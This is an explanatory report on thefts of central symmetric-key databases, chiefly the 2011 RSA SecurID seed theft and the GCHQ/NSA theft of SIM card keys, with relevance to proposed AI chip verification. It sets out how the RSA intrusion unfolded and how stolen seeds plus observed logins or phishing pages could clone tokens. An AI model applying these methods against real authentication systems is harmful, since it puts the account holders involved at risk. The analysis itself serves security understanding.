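# Breaches of central symmetric-key databases: the RSA SecurID seed theft and the SIM card key theft

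## Why checking symmetric keys requires a second copy of every secret

Device authentication means checking a device's identity over a network. Many systems do this with a symmetric key, a secret that both sides must hold because the same value creates and checks a message or code. The manufacturer builds one such key, the device secret, into each device, and whoever will later check the device keeps a copy. These copies accumulate in a key database, a central collection of device secrets or of data from which someone can compute them. A thief who copies that database can impersonate every device it covers without physical access to any of them.

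This report is mainly about two such thefts. In March 2011 the American security company RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID, its line of small tokens that display a changing login code. The intruders had taken the tokens' seeds, the secrets used to compute the codes. In 2010 and 2011, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the American National Security Agency (NSA) collected the secret keys of SIM cards in bulk. The Intercept (2015) reported this theft from documents supplied by the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, and named Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, as a target. Both cases are relevant to a proposal in AI policy for a regulator to keep a database of secrets built into AI chips.

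### One challenge and one response

Checking a device usually involves a challenge followed by a response. The glossary entry *Challenge-Response Protocol*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers a symmetric and a public-key form. In the symmetric form, K is the device's secret, and the verifier is the party that checks the device's answer.

1. The verifier picks a random number r, the challenge, and sends it to the device.
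2. The device computes MAC(K, r) and sends back the result.
3. The verifier takes its own copy of K, computes MAC(K, r) for itself and compares the two results.

If the two answers match, the verifier can conclude that the device holds K. The device never transmits K, so an eavesdropper sees only r and the device's answer.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that takes a key and a message and returns a string of fixed length. NIST expects an approved MAC to make it infeasible for anyone without the key to work out the code for a new message, even after seeing the codes for other messages. HMAC, a common construction, builds such a function from an ordinary cryptographic hash. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* describes its key as known only to the originator of the message and the intended receivers, which means that more than one party holds the secret.

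The challenge has to be new each time, or a thief could record one correct answer and send it again. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US guidelines on digital identity, requires a challenge of at least 64 bits that is unique over the device's lifetime, or random enough that a repeat is very unlikely. If an eavesdropper has recorded a device's answers to a million challenges, the chance that the next random 64-bit challenge is one of them is a million in 2^64, or about 5 in 100 trillion. Guessing the key is also much harder than stealing a copy. The same guidelines set a minimum strength of 112 bits, and an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 160 trillion years to try all 2^112.

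Step 3 is why the second copy of K exists. In principle the verifier could use a list of challenges and correct answers prepared in advance, but the list would run out, and someone holding K would have to produce the next one.

The verifier cannot protect K by storing only a hash of it, as websites do with passwords. For passwords, NIST requires the server to store only a salted hash, a one-way scrambling of the password with a random value mixed in. At login the user sends the password, and the server hashes it the same way and compares the results. A device never sends its secret, so the verifier has nothing to hash and compare. If both sides instead computed their MACs with a hash of K, that hash would be the key, and a thief would need only the hash. Encrypting the database protects a lost backup disk, but the verifier has to decrypt K whenever a device answers, and an intruder who controls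 the verifier may be able to do the same.

SecurID is a variation in which a clock supplies the challenge, because a token with only a display cannot receive one. *The RSA SecurID Problem*, which Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin published the day after RSA's disclosure, describes the mechanism. The token contains a clock T and a secret key K, which SecurID's users call the seed. It displays H(K, T), where H is a keyed hash function. The displayed value is the token code, usually six digits that change every 60 seconds. The user types this code with a username and a PIN. The server looks up the serial number of the user's token in one database and the K for that serial number in another, then repeats the calculation. NIST writes that the symmetric keys in one-time-code devices "are also present in the verifier" and need strong protection there.

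SIM cards work the same way. Each card holds a secret key called the Ki, and the mobile operator keeps a copy so that its network can check the card. A stolen Ki is more dangerous than a stolen token secret because the phone and the network also use the Ki to produce the keys that encrypt calls and data. A thief who has it can therefore intercept a subscriber's calls and data as well as impersonate the subscriber.

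Engineers still propose new systems of this type. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes one that provides cryptographic evidence of an electricity meter's identity and state, which is called attestation. The utility's management system sends the meter a fresh random number. The meter condenses its sensitive data into a single hash value and uses its symmetric key to compute an HMAC that ties this value to the random number. The utility checks the result with its own copy of the key. Symmetric keys are attractive here because meters have little energy and bandwidth, and public-key operations are more demanding.

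### What changes with a public-key signature

A digital signature scheme gives the two sides different keys. The device signs the challenge r with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to produce signatures. The verifier could therefore publish all its public keys without helping an intruder impersonate a device. But an intruder who reads a database of symmetric keys can answer any challenge to any device whose key is in it. A million 128-bit keys take up only 16 megabytes, about as much as a handful of phone photographs.

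NIST requires a verifier to protect both symmetric and public keys against modification, because someone who can replace a device's public key with their own can impersonate that device. The verifier must also protect symmetric keys against disclosure. At the highest of its three assurance levels, NIST requires devices that log in by a cryptographic protocol to use public-key cryptography. The stated reason is to protect their secrets "from compromise of the verifier".

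Tamper-resistant hardware makes K hard to extract from the device, and a thief who succeeds gets only that device's secret. But the hardware doesn't protect the copy of K in the verifier's database, which also holds the secrets for all the other devices.

Symmetric keys also require trust in the verifier's staff, because an employee with access to the database can compute a valid answer for a device that never sent one. If the device's owner and the verifier disagree about whether the device gave a certain answer, the MAC cannot settle the dispute, because either side could have computed that MAC. A signature can settle it if the private key has never left the device.

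A manufacturer could generate private keys at the factory, load them into the devices and keep copies, which would be as dangerous as a symmetric key database. But nobody needs those copies to check signatures, so a device can generate its own key pair and release only the public key.

AI chips may face the same choice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would give a regulator evidence of their location or training runs, or that would work only with a licence. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported AI chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration in November 2026 for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately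 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain a private key that could be used for such checks. If quantum computers break today's public-key signatures, symmetric keys are one candidate to replace them, but a regulator using symmetric keys would have to hold a secret for every chip.

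### Where the copies are

The scheme requires only two copies of K, one in the device and one at the verifier. There are usually more, because K has to be sent to both from wherever it is generated, and because people make backups. The thieves went after different copies in the two thefts.

The factory has K first, and whoever generates it must both write it into a device and record which device received it, because the verifier cannot use a key without knowing whose it is. For SIM cards this happens in a personalisation centre, the factory where the card maker writes the Ki into each card along with the IMSI, the number that identifies the subscription and that the network uses to find the right Ki. A single centre makes cards for many operators in large batches, and the cryptographer Matthew Green told The Intercept that a thief there could presumably get many keys at once.

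The factory's record could be a single master secret rather than a list of keys. Bellovin wrote that a token maker might be tempted to compute every key from such a secret, K′, and the token's serial number, as K = G(K′, serial number), where G is another hash function. The manufacturer can then recompute any key on demand, but so can a thief who has K′ and knows the serial numbers of a particular customer's tokens. Bellovin was listing possibilities when RSA had said very little, and he was careful not to accuse the company of building its system this way.

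A vendor may also keep copies of its customers' keys after delivery, because backup is a useful service to sell. A customer that loses its key database cannot log in any of its users, and, as Bellovin observed, not every customer is careful about backups. But this puts the keys of many customers in one place, and a customer that guards its own server well is still exposed if the vendor fails to protect its copies. In the SecurID case, the thieves attacked the vendor. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* printed a June 2011 letter in which RSA's chief, Art Coviello, told customers that the company had detected the attack on its own systems.

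The vendor sends the keys to the customer as a file. A SIM card maker, for example, has to give the operator the Ki of every card in each batch. Some of these files went by courier, but The Intercept reported that email and FTP, an old protocol for moving files over the internet, were more common. GCHQ focused on this stage and developed a way to pick the files out of intercepted traffic. If the encryption on a file is weak or missing, a thief who intercepts it doesn't need to break into the factory or the operator.

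The last copy is on the customer's own server, which needs it to authenticate users. A company that uses SecurID stores only the seeds of its own employees' tokens, so a break-in exposes only that company, while a mobile operator stores the Ki of every subscriber. According to the documents in The Intercept, GCHQ claimed to have also penetrated some operators' authentication servers. In 2025, hackers stole subscribers' SIM keys from the South Korean operator SK Telecom's own systems.

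## How RSA stored the SecurID seeds and how they were stolen

RSA kept its copies of the SecurID seeds on a server that its staff called the "seed warehouse". Most of what outsiders know about this server comes from *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which the journalist Andy Greenberg published in WIRED in May 2021, ten years after the theft. Two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and David Castignola, also told their story on Malicious Life, a podcast that the security company Cybereason made with WIRED, and they disagree with Greenberg about how much the thieves got.

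### From the factory to the customer

RSA generated each seed on its manufacturing network and programmed it into a token. *RSA SecurID hardware token reverse engineering*, an account of an attempt to extract the seed from an expired banking token, describes seven electrical contacts under the rubber label on the token's back. RSA probably used them to write the seed after another factory had assembled the token. RSA would also have recorded the token's serial number and the time its clock started.

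RSA kept a copy of each seed in the seed warehouse. According to Greenberg, one internet-connected server pulled a number of seeds from the warehouse through a firewall every 15 minutes. RSA encrypted these seeds, wrote them to a CD and sent the CD to the customer that had bought the tokens. The customer then loaded the seeds onto its own server.

After sending out the CD, RSA kept its copy of the seeds in the warehouse as a backup, in case the customer's server or CD failed. The warehouse therefore held the seeds of tokens already in use as well as those of unsold tokens. If RSA had deleted each seed on delivery, a thief could have taken only the seeds of unsold tokens, and RSA could have scrapped those tokens.

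In *The RSA SecurID Problem*, Bellovin wrote that a vendor with such backups should keep them encrypted and offline, with strong physical protection. He found it hard to imagine that RSA didn't understand this, and suspected a flaw in its administrative software instead. At least one customer, which described its response to the breach in SecurityWeek, kept the records containing its tokens' seeds offline.

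The token itself protected its seed well. It stored the seed in memory that needed constant power, so removing the battery erased the seed and left the display flashing 888888. An attempt to read the seed from a banking token failed.

### A network with one connection

Because of the 15-minute link, the manufacturing network was not air-gapped (disconnected from all other networks), although people at RSA described it that way. The link had a firewall, but a firewall mainly controls which machines may connect and how. RSA had set this one to admit the internet-connected server, and it could not detect when an intruder had taken that server over. The intruder could then request seeds as the server normally did, only much more often.

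RSA had a business reason for the link, since every sale of tokens required a new set of seeds. With a real air gap, an employee would have had to carry disks from the manufacturing network to the machine that prepared the customers' CDs. That would have taken time and labour, though RSA was already using disks to send the seeds to customers. Bellovin saw a similar difficulty with any database of master secrets, which the vendor is reluctant to take offline because some customer will always need it.

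### The intrusion

The thieves got in with an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" that had an Excel spreadsheet attached. Uri Rivner, RSA's head of new technologies, said they sent it to two small groups of employees whom nobody would consider especially valuable targets. iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA* adds that the message went to the junk folder, where one employee found it intriguing enough to retrieve and open. The copy in Qualys' *Into the Darkness* (2011) is addressed to one RSA employee and copied to three more, and it appears to come from a partner company that RSA's staff knew.

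Accounts differ on whether the thieves had broken into one of RSA's partners first. Rivner's version begins with the email to RSA. Curry, a senior executive at the time, said in Cybereason's *RSA Breach* that the attackers had "hacked upstream in our supply chain", starting with a human resources partner whose security was much weaker. He said this partner had been exchanging recruitment spreadsheets with RSA, which would explain why someone opened the file. The podcast's narrator, however, says the email only looked as if it came from a partner. The sender's address doesn't show which account is right, because anyone can forge one.

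The spreadsheet contained a hidden Flash object that exploited a flaw in Flash Player that Adobe did not yet know about. Opening the file installed Poison Ivy, a program that lets someone control a computer remotely, record what its user types and copy its files.

From there the intruders spread by logging in as RSA's own employees. In *RSA/EMC* (2011), Rick Wanner, a volunteer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, summarised Rivner's explanation that the malware captured user account credentials so that the attackers could reach more valuable targets. An intruder who logs in with an employee's username and password is hard to tell from the employee. The intruders also knew how RSA named its computers and organised Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts. RSA's president, Tom Heiser, said this knowledge helped them pass off their activity as normal traffic, according to eWeek's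 *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011).

According to Greenberg's chronology, RSA's security staff began to detect the intrusion on 8 March. Curry said the analysts chose to watch the intruders to learn who they were and what they wanted, and planned to remove them on 15 March. Watching an intruder is common, but it is risky when the intruder may be close to something the company can't replace. Curry did not say whether the analysts were already watching when the thieves reached the seeds.

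The thieves spent nine hours copying seeds out of the warehouse through the one server that had access to it. They collected the data on other machines inside RSA, where they compressed and encrypted it, as FCW's *Anatomy of the attack on RSA* (2011) describes. They then sent it to a server at a hosting company they had also broken into. RSA had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving its network, but Castignola said it had become corrupted and let the data out.

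An RSA employee noticed the outgoing data because its pattern looked wrong, and shut down production. Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 116* dates this to Monday 14 March, but in the same episode Castignola said it happened three or four days earlier. He also remembered servers going offline and a feeling of dread on the night of Friday 11 March, which fits the earlier date better.

RSA's staff traced the stolen file to the hosting company's server and tried but failed to delete it. eWeek's *RSA SecurID* reports that the thieves moved the data from that server to another. RSA disconnected its network and began to rebuild it. Curry said the company was not sure of the breach until the morning of Wednesday 16 March, and it told the public the next day.

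In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Coviello (2011) emphasised that RSA had discovered the attack while it was in progress. He cited a Verizon study in which victims learned of the breach from someone else in 86 percent of cases. RSA did much better by detecting the intruders itself within a week of the first warning, but this was too late, because a key database is small enough to copy in a working day.

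### How long it takes to copy 40 million seeds

A rough calculation shows that nine hours was enough. SecurID had about 40 million users in at least 30,000 organisations, according to Kirk (2011), in *RSA chief says two groups for SecurID breach*. Suppose the warehouse held one seed for each user. Nine hours is 32,400 seconds, so the thieves would have had to copy

40,000,000 / 32,400 ≈ 1,200 seeds per second.

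This fits the server's logs, which, according to Greenberg, showed thousands of requests a second. Normally the server would have connected to the warehouse only 36 times in nine hours.

At 16 bytes each, the size of a 128-bit key, 40 million seeds take up only 640 megabytes and would fit on a single CD of the kind that RSA sent to its customers. Spread over nine hours, that is about 20 kilobytes a second, roughly three times the speed of a dial-up modem. An alarm triggered only by large transfers could easily have missed the theft, but a limit on the number of requests would have caught it almost immediately.

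The number of seeds may have been higher. Castignola spoke of about 80 million users, and the study of the banking token gives a figure of close to 100 million tokens ever made. If the warehouse still held a seed for each of those tokens, the thieves would have had to copy about 3,100 seeds a second, for a total of 1.6 gigabytes, which is also consistent with the logs. Serial numbers and dates would have added to that total, and compression would have reduced it.

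The arithmetic shows that the thieves had enough time to copy everything, but not that they did so or that they could read what they took.

### The dispute over what the thieves got

According to Greenberg, the thieves appeared to have taken the whole collection, but former executives said RSA never confirmed that the full list had left the company intact and unencrypted. Castignola said RSA had interrupted the copying partway through, and the podcast's narrator says only about half of the data got out. Half of the 40 million seeds would still be 20 million, so whether the thieves could read them matters more than whether they took them all.

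Castignola said that when RSA examined the stolen data, it found one encrypted container inside another. It managed to open the outer one and saw that it held secret material for SecurID. Nobody knew whether the thieves had the key to the inner one, without which the file was useless to them. Curry described the hope inside the company as "if you got something encrypted, no breach."

Curry said that attackers tried again in April 2011, five weeks after the first attack, and failed because RSA's systems were still shut down. RSA first assumed that they wanted the rest of the file. In October it found evidence that they had probably come back for the key, and Curry concluded that they had never had the key and that the breach was "probably a non-event". He said the executives decided not to announce this because customers had already replaced what they needed to and more news coverage could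 do harm.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Also in October 2011, Coviello told the House committee that RSA knew of one case in which information stolen from it appeared to have been a factor in an attack on another organisation, which reported that the attack had failed. This was the attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told the Senate in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012) that at least one US defence contractor had fallen victim to "actors wielding counterfeit credentials" after the intrusion at RSA. Attackers could not have used the encrypted file to counterfeit credentials unless they could decrypt it.

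Curry's inference from the April attempt is also weaker than it looks, because the thieves may have lacked the key to one file and still had readable seeds from another source. The encryption that mattered to customers took place when RSA prepared the CDs, after the seeds had left the warehouse. An intruder who controlled the server that retrieved the seeds might have copied them before that step, or found the key on a machine that used it. Curry and Castignola did not explain where the inner container came from or where RSA kept its key, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

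Curry and Castignola also had their reputations at stake. Curry was defending a company whose technology he had helped to run, on a podcast made by his later employer, and he offered no documents. But he had direct knowledge of the investigation, and Alexander's accounts of the theft were imprecise and did not mention seeds. Alexander said in his written statement that intruders had compromised "the security of the algorithm" in the tokens, and he told senators at the hearing that they had taken "certifications and underlying software".

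RSA's conduct in March 2011 suggests that it could not rule out that the seeds had been stolen. It would not say whether the thieves had taken token records, but when customers asked if it had stopped making and distributing tokens, it acknowledged an interruption to its operations. The blog Securology (2011) took the halt as evidence that the thieves had the seeds, since a company would otherwise have little reason to stop shipping tokens. RSA later offered to replace customers' tokens.

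The thieves probably obtained at least some usable seeds, but no one has proven whether they obtained all of them. The difference mattered little to RSA's customers at the time, because no customer could find out whether its own seeds had been stolen.

### Who was behind the theft

RSA said in October 2011 that two groups had carried out the attack and that a nation-state was behind them, but it refused to name the country. Its executives described the relationship between the groups differently. Heiser said they had not worked together before. Coviello said one had supported the other and that one was "very visible and one less so", according to Dark Reading's *RSA Pins SecurID Attacks On Nation State* (2011). Curry told the podcast that the more skilled group had hacked the less skilled one, which sounds more like theft between rivals than support. All three men worked for RSA, so there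 is no independent confirmation that there were two groups.

Curry did name the country, China. He said RSA's first clue was that the intruders' working day was almost exactly 12 hours out of step with RSA's in Massachusetts. About eight people were at keyboards, and they took regular lunch breaks. China is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Massachusetts, depending on the season. But several other countries share China's time zone, and intruders can choose their hours to mislead.

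The malware provided better evidence. Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security company Dell SecureWorks, was studying a program related to one the RSA intruders had used. Stewart (2011) explains in *HTran and the Advanced Persistent Threat* that the program contacted its control server and received a plain-text error message instead of the normal reply. The message came from HTran, a tool that relays traffic so that investigators see only the relay's address. When the relay failed to reach the machine behind it, the error message revealed where that machine was.

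Stewart's team used this mistake to check 1,000 addresses from earlier espionage campaigns, and found a short list of networks behind the relays. These networks belonged to internet providers in Beijing and Shanghai, including the state-owned China Unicom, according to eWeek's *Malware Behind RSA Breach, Other Attacks Traced Back to Chinese Networks*. The providers are so large that nobody could identify the users without the Chinese government's help. Stewart was also unsure whether the machines he had found were the last in the chain. He later linked the same family of code to at least 64 campaigns and about 100 victims, as CRN's *RSA SecurID Breach Malware Tied To Scores Of Other Attacks* reports, and traced it to networks in Beijing.

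The apparent motive also suggests espionage. The only known attempt to use the stolen information was against a weapons maker, though criminals would have had many uses for login codes. In 2011, the security company F-Secure described the prevailing theory that a state wanted military secrets from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, could not get past their SecurID tokens, and attacked RSA to get what it needed. Coviello made the same point without naming anyone, warning companies that a nation-state "might use you to go after someone else".

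Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos thought it "very odd" to blame a country without naming it, and said in October 2011 that he had seen nothing to convince him that a state had to be involved. Coviello conceded that RSA lacked the forensic evidence to attribute the attack, according to iTnews' *RSA attacked by two groups*.

The US government came close to publicly accusing China in March 2012. Alexander's written statement did not mention China in its passages on RSA, but at the hearing Senator Carl Levin asked him for examples of technology stolen in what Levin called China's industrial espionage campaign. Alexander replied that the Chinese were stealing a great deal of defence equipment and gave the RSA theft as a recent public example (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command*, 2012). Breaking Defense's *China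 Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) reported this as confirmation that China was responsible. That is the natural reading of his answer, although he never said so in a single sentence. As director of the NSA, he had access to intelligence that Stewart and RSA did not, so his answer carries more weight than the network addresses, but he presented none of that intelligence in public.

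## What an attacker could do with a stolen SecurID seed

Someone who has a token's seed can compute every code the token will display until it expires, using only the seed, the time and, in newer tokens, the serial number. Logging in also requires information that RSA never held. RSA cited this in March 2011 to reassure its customers, but it protected them less than RSA suggested.

### RSA's older 64-bit function

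SecurID originally used a function that John Brainard designed in 1985 and that RSA never published. In December 2000, someone who had reverse-engineered it posted source code on the internet. *Cryptanalysis of the Alleged SecurID Hash Function* (Biryukov, Lano and Preneel, 2003) describes how the posted code turns a 64-bit seed and the time into a token code.

1. The token counts the minutes since the start of 1986 and rounds down to an even number.
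2. It repeats the bytes of this count until they fill 64 bits.
3. It rearranges the 64 bits in an order that depends on the seed.
4. It scrambles the result in four rounds of 64 small steps, each of which uses one bit of the key. After each round it combines the output with the key, so that the next round uses a different one.
5. It rearranges the bits again and converts them into 16 decimal digits.

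A six-digit token shows the last six of these digits in even minutes and the six before them in odd minutes, so it has to do the calculation only once every two minutes.

The scrambling in step 4 is weak because two different times sometimes produce the same output, which reveals information about the seed. Biryukov and his co-authors considered an attacker who points a camera at a token and records every code. About 10 percent of tokens would show at least one such coincidence within two months, and 35 percent within a year. Once a token did, the attacker could work out its seed in about 2^48 (280 trillion) computations. This was a serious flaw, but the attacker had to watch one particular token for months and would usually get nothing. A thief with RSA's seed records would have the seeds for every token at once.

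### The AES function

In February 2003 RSA began to issue tokens with a 128-bit seed that use AES, the US government's standard encryption algorithm. Vin McLellan (2004), in *RE: securid AES tokens*, explained the new function on a mailing list for firewall administrators. McLellan had worked for RSA as a consultant. AES encrypts blocks of 128 bits, and the token fills one block with the time (64 bits), its own serial number (32 bits) and padding (32 bits). If K is the seed, T the time and s the serial number, then

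token code = D(AES_K(T ‖ s ‖ padding)),

where ‖ joins strings of bits end to end and D reduces the encrypted block to six or eight digits.

The serial number is there to stop an attacker from calculating one table of codes and using it against every token. With the serial number in the block, the attacker has to attack each token separately, and 2^128 possible seeds are far too many to try. But this doesn't help if the attacker has stolen a record that lists the seed and serial number together.

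The SecurID algorithm was not secret. RSA offered software versions of the token for phones and handheld computers as free downloads, and McLellan remarked that a design distributed in this way "obviously can't be much of a secret". A week after RSA's disclosure, VandenBrink (2011) pointed out in *The Recent RSA Breach* that the popular hacking tool Cain could already calculate codes from a seed and a serial number. Today python-securid, a free code library, can do the same. Designers of cryptographic systems normally assume that attackers know the algorithm, so they rely only on keeping the key secret. Once the seeds were stolen, the algorithm gave SecurID's customers no further protection.

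RSA also digitally signed its seed files, and its servers accepted only seeds with a valid signature. This kept customers from using home-made tokens with RSA's server. It didn't stop a thief, because the customer had already registered the stolen seed for the real token, and the server can't distinguish a code the token displayed from one somebody else computed.

### What else a login requires

To log in as a particular employee, an attacker with stolen seeds needs the employee's username and PIN, and has to know which seed belongs to that employee's token. In a Q&A for customers, which Securology reproduced with sceptical commentary, RSA emphasised that an attacker would need information about the token, the customer, the individual users and their PINs, and that some of this information "is never held by RSA".

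Usernames are easy to find or guess. VandenBrink suggested taking employees' names from LinkedIn or the company's website and trying the usual combinations of first and last name.

The PIN is harder to get. Users chose their own PINs of four to eight characters, and many organisations used only four digits. If the server locks an account after five wrong attempts, an attacker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. The chance is higher in practice because some people choose obvious PINs such as 1234. Some organisations also used SecurID without a PIN, according to *RSA compromise*, an analysis by the security company SecureWorks from soon after the disclosure.

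An attacker who has only RSA's files cannot tell which token belongs to which user, because only the customer's own server recorded that. But users type their username, PIN and token code together every time they log in, so an attacker who observes a login gets the username and PIN directly and can use the code to find the seed. VandenBrink argued that, without the customer's records, even the theft of every seed and serial number was not yet a reason to panic. That holds only if the attacker has nothing but RSA's files, and VandenBrink himself warned that a program recording keystrokes on a user's computer could capture the PIN, "and all is lost".

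### Matching a user to a seed

Suppose a thief has 40 million seeds and sees a user type one six-digit code at a known time. The thief computes the code that each seed would have produced in that minute and keeps the seeds that match. There are a million possible codes, so a wrong seed matches by chance one time in a million, and about

40,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 40

wrong seeds remain along with the right one. The thief could try these 41 seeds at the login page, but with five attempts before the account locks, the chance of success is only about 12 percent.

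A second code from the same user is almost always enough to identify their seed. Each of the 40 wrong seeds that matched the first code has a one in a million chance of matching the second, so there is about a 1 in 25,000 chance that any wrong seed is left.

This assumes that the thief knows what time the token's clock shows. Token clocks drift, and McLellan explained that the customer's server keeps track of how far each one is off. The thief doesn't have that record, so has to try a range of clock errors. If the range is ten minutes fast to ten minutes slow, for example, each seed has 21 possible codes instead of one. About 840 wrong combinations of a seed and a clock error would then match the first observed code.

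A token's clock error hardly changes between two logins on the same day, however, so each of the 840 combinations predicts only one code for the second login. The expected number of wrong combinations that also match the second code is 0.00084, or about 1 in 1,200. A thief who allowed all 21 clock errors again for the second login would still have only a 1 in 57 chance of being left with a wrong match, and could wait for a third code.

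The thief can do all of this offline, where the customer's server can't detect it or lock the account. The first step takes 840 million computations, or about a minute and a half at ten million per second, and the second is almost instant.

The search would have been even easier with RSA's record of which customer had bought which tokens. Greenberg's investigation for WIRED describes how Bill Duane, a senior RSA engineer, learned late at night that the thieves had reached the seeds. He and an IT manager went into the data centre and unplugged network cables one by one, cutting off manufacturing, customer orders and the company's website. He hoped above all to protect the information linking seeds to customers.

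Lockheed Martin had about 45,000 tokens, according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). A thief who knew which seeds RSA had sent to Lockheed could ignore all the others.

| Seeds to search | Clock errors allowed | Wrong matches expected after one code | Wrong matches expected after two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (all customers) | None | 40 | 0.00004 |
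| 40 million (all customers) | Up to 10 minutes either way | 840 | 0.00084 |
| 45,000 (one customer) | None | 0.045 | 0.00000005 |
| 45,000 (one customer) | Up to 10 minutes either way | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |

A thief who has the customer records usually needs to observe only one login to identify the user's seed. Even if the token's clock error is unknown, that login leaves about two candidate seeds, and the thief can try both. Without the records, the thief needs two logins. If the thief has already infected the user's computer, that may mean waiting until the next day. Lacking the records therefore slowed an attacker who could observe logins, but couldn't stop them.

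Attackers could capture token codes by recording users' keystrokes or sending them to a fake login page. Securology described the fake page five days after RSA's disclosure and noted that it could ask for the "next tokencode", as the real server sometimes does, to get a second code immediately. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* suggested a simpler trick, pretending to carry out a security audit and asking users for the serial numbers on their tokens. RSA told customers to warn their users never to give out serial numbers or token codes.

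Fake login pages threatened SecurID users even before the theft. But a token code is valid for only about a minute, so an attacker without the seed has to use it at once and trick the user again for the next login. An attacker with the seeds can use the same trick to get a working copy of the token.

### The attack on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin (2011) announced on 28 May that it had detected a "significant and tenacious attack" on its network on 21 May, about two months after the theft from RSA. Lockheed is the largest US defence contractor and makes fighter planes and spy satellites. The company said it had detected the attack almost immediately and had lost no customer, programme or employee data.

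On 3 June 2011, Lockheed told reporters that the theft from RSA had been "a direct contributing factor" in the attack on its network. *Lockheed Says Hacker Used Stolen SecurID Data* (New York Times, 2011) cited government and industry officials who said the hackers had combined RSA's data with other techniques to piece together the coded password of a contractor with access to Lockheed's system.

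Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, gave more detail at a conference in 2013. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that the intruder used valid credentials from one of Lockheed's business partners, including the user's SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said, which is hard to reconcile with Lockheed's original claim that it detected the attack almost immediately. His staff first thought the intruder was a new person in the department. They became suspicious when the intruder went after data unrelated to the real user's job and tried to move it out in stages. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, which covers the same talk, adds that the attackers had first broken into one of Lockheed's suppliers.

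The matching problem could explain this detour. Attackers who had the seeds would still have needed to watch somebody log in, and a supplier's computers were probably easier to get into than Lockheed's. From there they could have recorded a username, a PIN and a few codes. Adegbite didn't say this happened, but it fits his account and the officials' description of a password pieced together from several sources.

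Ten years later, an unnamed Lockheed source gave WIRED the most specific evidence that the attackers had seeds. The source said the company had watched the attackers enter SecurID codes in real time and had confirmed that the targeted users still had their tokens. After Lockheed replaced those tokens, the attackers kept entering the old tokens' codes, which no longer worked.

The first observation rules out a lost or stolen token, but not malicious software on the user's computer that passed on each code as the user typed it. The second makes such software unlikely, because it would have passed on codes from the new tokens once users had switched to them. Any recorded codes from the old tokens would have expired long before, so to keep producing current codes for those tokens, the hackers must have been computing them from the seeds.

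This still doesn't prove that the seeds came from RSA, because Lockheed's own SecurID server also had to hold them. But RSA had lost information about SecurID two months earlier, and nobody has reported a theft of seeds from Lockheed. The bigger weakness is that the account comes from an anonymous source and Lockheed has not published the forensic evidence behind it.

RSA accepted the link at the time. In an open letter of 6 June 2011, Coviello wrote that the company had confirmed on 2 June that the stolen information "had been used as an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed, as quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*. He called it the "only confirmed use to date" of the information, according to Redmondmag's *RSA Tokens Used in Hack* (2011). The same letter offered to replace tokens, so the admission was expensive, and RSA would hardly have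 made it without good reason. It is less clear whether RSA had checked the evidence itself. The New York Times reported only that RSA officials "accepted Lockheed's findings", and in October Coviello used the vaguer phrase "it has been indicated" before Congress.

In 2021 Coviello contradicted his letter, telling WIRED, "I don't think that Lockheed's attack was related to us at all." Curry, Castignola and Duane doubted that the thieves had a complete and readable set of seeds. They also argued that using the seeds required a customer list, which nobody had confirmed was stolen. But a thief who can watch two logins doesn't need that list, and the thieves needed only the seeds of the users they were targeting. It is unclear whether they could read the seeds, but what Lockheed says it saw is evidence that they could read some of them. None of the four executives explained how else the hackers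 could have produced codes from tokens that were still in their users' possession, or why RSA had confirmed the link in 2011 if it wasn't true.

The US government sided with Lockheed. Alexander blamed the RSA theft for the counterfeit credentials and told the Senate that intruders had breached the systems of some SecurID users outside the Defense Department soon afterwards. The department had replaced all its RSA tokens and had seen no related intrusions. Alexander may have had his own evidence, since the NSA had helped with RSA's investigation, or he may have been repeating the findings that Lockheed had been reporting to the government.

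The attackers very likely used seeds stolen from RSA against Lockheed. Lockheed's account has been consistent since 2011, and it explains details that the executives' denial does not. The claim that the attackers left with nothing is less certain, because only Lockheed's word supports it. In June 2011, SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that security experts doubted that the company had revealed the full extent of the intrusion.

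### L-3 and Northrop Grumman

Press reports in May and June 2011 named two more defence contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman, as victims, but the evidence for both is much weaker.

The evidence in L-3's case is mainly a leaked memo in which an executive wrote that the company had been "actively targeted with penetration attacks leveraging the compromised information". eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* (2011) reported that attackers had hit L-3 with codes from a cloned token. The quoted sentence doesn't support this, because it mentions neither cloned tokens nor a successful attack. It would also fit a wave of emails asking L-3's employees for their token codes. It does show that the executive believed the attacks were connected to the RSA breach.

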